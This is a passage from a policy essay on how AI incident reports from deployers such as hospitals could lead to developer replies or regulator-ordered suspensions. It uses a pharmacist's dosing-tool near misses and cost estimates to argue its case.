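Compulsory reporting can still be incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with the duty to report bad reactions to vaccines. They conclude that such systems work better where reporters share an interest in reducing the risk, or where the rules include incentives such as a safe harbour. The ASRS has both the shared interest and the incentives.

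False alarms would mostly take up the agency's staff time. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory cyber incident reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far greater. To keep the reports manageable, they recommend starting with a narrow list of harms and extending it later. The list should be limited by how serious the possible harm is, whether or not it has happened, so that it still covers the pharmacist's three near misses.

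They also suggest exempting developers from some reporting if they test their products thoroughly before release and publish a summary. That would be a mistake for tools like hers, whose fault appeared only after a laboratory renamed a data field.

The FDA already runs such a mixed system for medical devices, and California's SB 53 is a limited version for frontier AI. Perez notes that outsiders will see only an anonymised annual summary of the California reports.

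### More weight for what deployers know

The AI Act will require a hospital to suspend a system it suspects is dangerous, but Perez objects that the hospital's knowledge gives it no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

He compares hospitals and banks with airlines. An airline doesn't build its aircraft, but it has its own engineers and data from its flights, so it can challenge the manufacturer's account of a fault. It can also rely on compulsory reporting and an independent investigator. A hospital usually cannot inspect the model it uses, and regulators are only beginning to build the expertise to do so. Hospitals and regulators therefore depend on what the developer tells them.

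Among other changes, Perez proposes giving deployers access to the developer's validation and testing records. The pharmacist's hospital could then see whether anyone had tested the system with an empty kidney field. If nobody had, her three cases would be much harder to dismiss as user error.

The hospital would still decide only about its own use, and the authority would decide about everyone else's. A false alarm would take up some staff time and might expose a trade secret, though a confidentiality agreement could largely prevent such exposure. A greater difficulty is that a small welfare office may have nobody who can read the test records. No AI law seems to have tried this arrangement, but airlines' experience suggests that it can work for organisations large enough to employ their own engineers.

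### Required replies and temporary suspension

A simpler rule would require the developer to answer each confirmed report within, for example, 30 days, saying whether it had reproduced the fault and what it would do. The developer would decide what to answer, and the authority would check only that an answer had arrived. The pharmacist would then learn whether her work had led to anything, which Christensen considers very important.

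The cost depends on which reports need an answer. If answering a report takes an hour of an engineer's time, at $100 an hour, answering the 575 unchecked flags in the earlier example would cost $57,500 and reveal 80 real failures, or about $720 per failure. Answering only the roughly 89 flags that a colleague had confirmed would cost about $8,900 and reveal 64 failures, or about $140 per failure.

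Coroners in England and Wales already use something similar. If a coroner writes to an organisation about a danger that could cause further deaths, the organisation must reply within 56 days, though there is no penalty for not replying. California and Connecticut require large frontier AI developers to keep their own employees informed about warnings sent through an anonymous internal channel, but people outside the company, such as a hospital pharmacist, have no such right.

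A stronger rule would suspend a system after repeated reports, at least until someone had investigated. Existing laws and bills come close, but none of those Perez describes counts near misses from several deployers. Vietnam's AI law lets authorities order a temporary suspension after a serious incident. In South Korea, the head of a central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health. California's PAUSE Act, which did not pass, would have paused a companion chatbot if a user showed credible signs of a crisis twice within 72 hours. It could have resumed only after one of the company's own human moderators had reviewed the case.

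A fixed number of reports would be a poor trigger for suspending a tool. Suppose each hospital has a 2% chance of sending a mistaken report about a tool in any month, and three reports in a month suspend it. A tool used in 200 hospitals would get at least three mistaken reports in about three months out of four, while a tool used in ten hospitals would almost never get that many. The rule would mainly suspend widely used tools, and a competitor could abuse it.

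Gomez and colleagues suggest a better approach for harms that occur constantly at a low level. Banks expect some fraud losses and escalate only if losses exceed a set tolerance. An authority could likewise look for an abnormal rise in the rate of reports, adjusted for how many hospitals use the tool.

The scope of the suspension matters even more. In the example at the start, a real fault causes about $9,600 of expected harm a week across all the hospitals. Having 200 hospitals work out doses by hand for kidney patients only, at $1,500 a year each, would cost about $5,800 a week. Suspending the tool for those patients is therefore worthwhile if the fault is more than 60% likely to be real. One unchecked flag (14% likely) would not be enough, but a flag that a colleague had confirmed (72% likely) would be. If kidney patients account for one order in 20, suspending the whole tool would cost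 about $115,000 a week, which would be too much even if the fault were certain. These figures leave out the mistakes people make when calculating doses by hand.

The authority should decide on any suspension, because the developer has too much to lose from one and the inspector cannot see how other hospitals use the tool. The limits Perez sets out for emergency orders against AI agents would also suit this case. Each order should give reasons, state the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short time unless the authority shows again that it is necessary. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and get a decision within five days, while the order stayed in force.

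In Austin, such a rule would have let a regulator decide on the suspension during school travel hours that Waymo refused.
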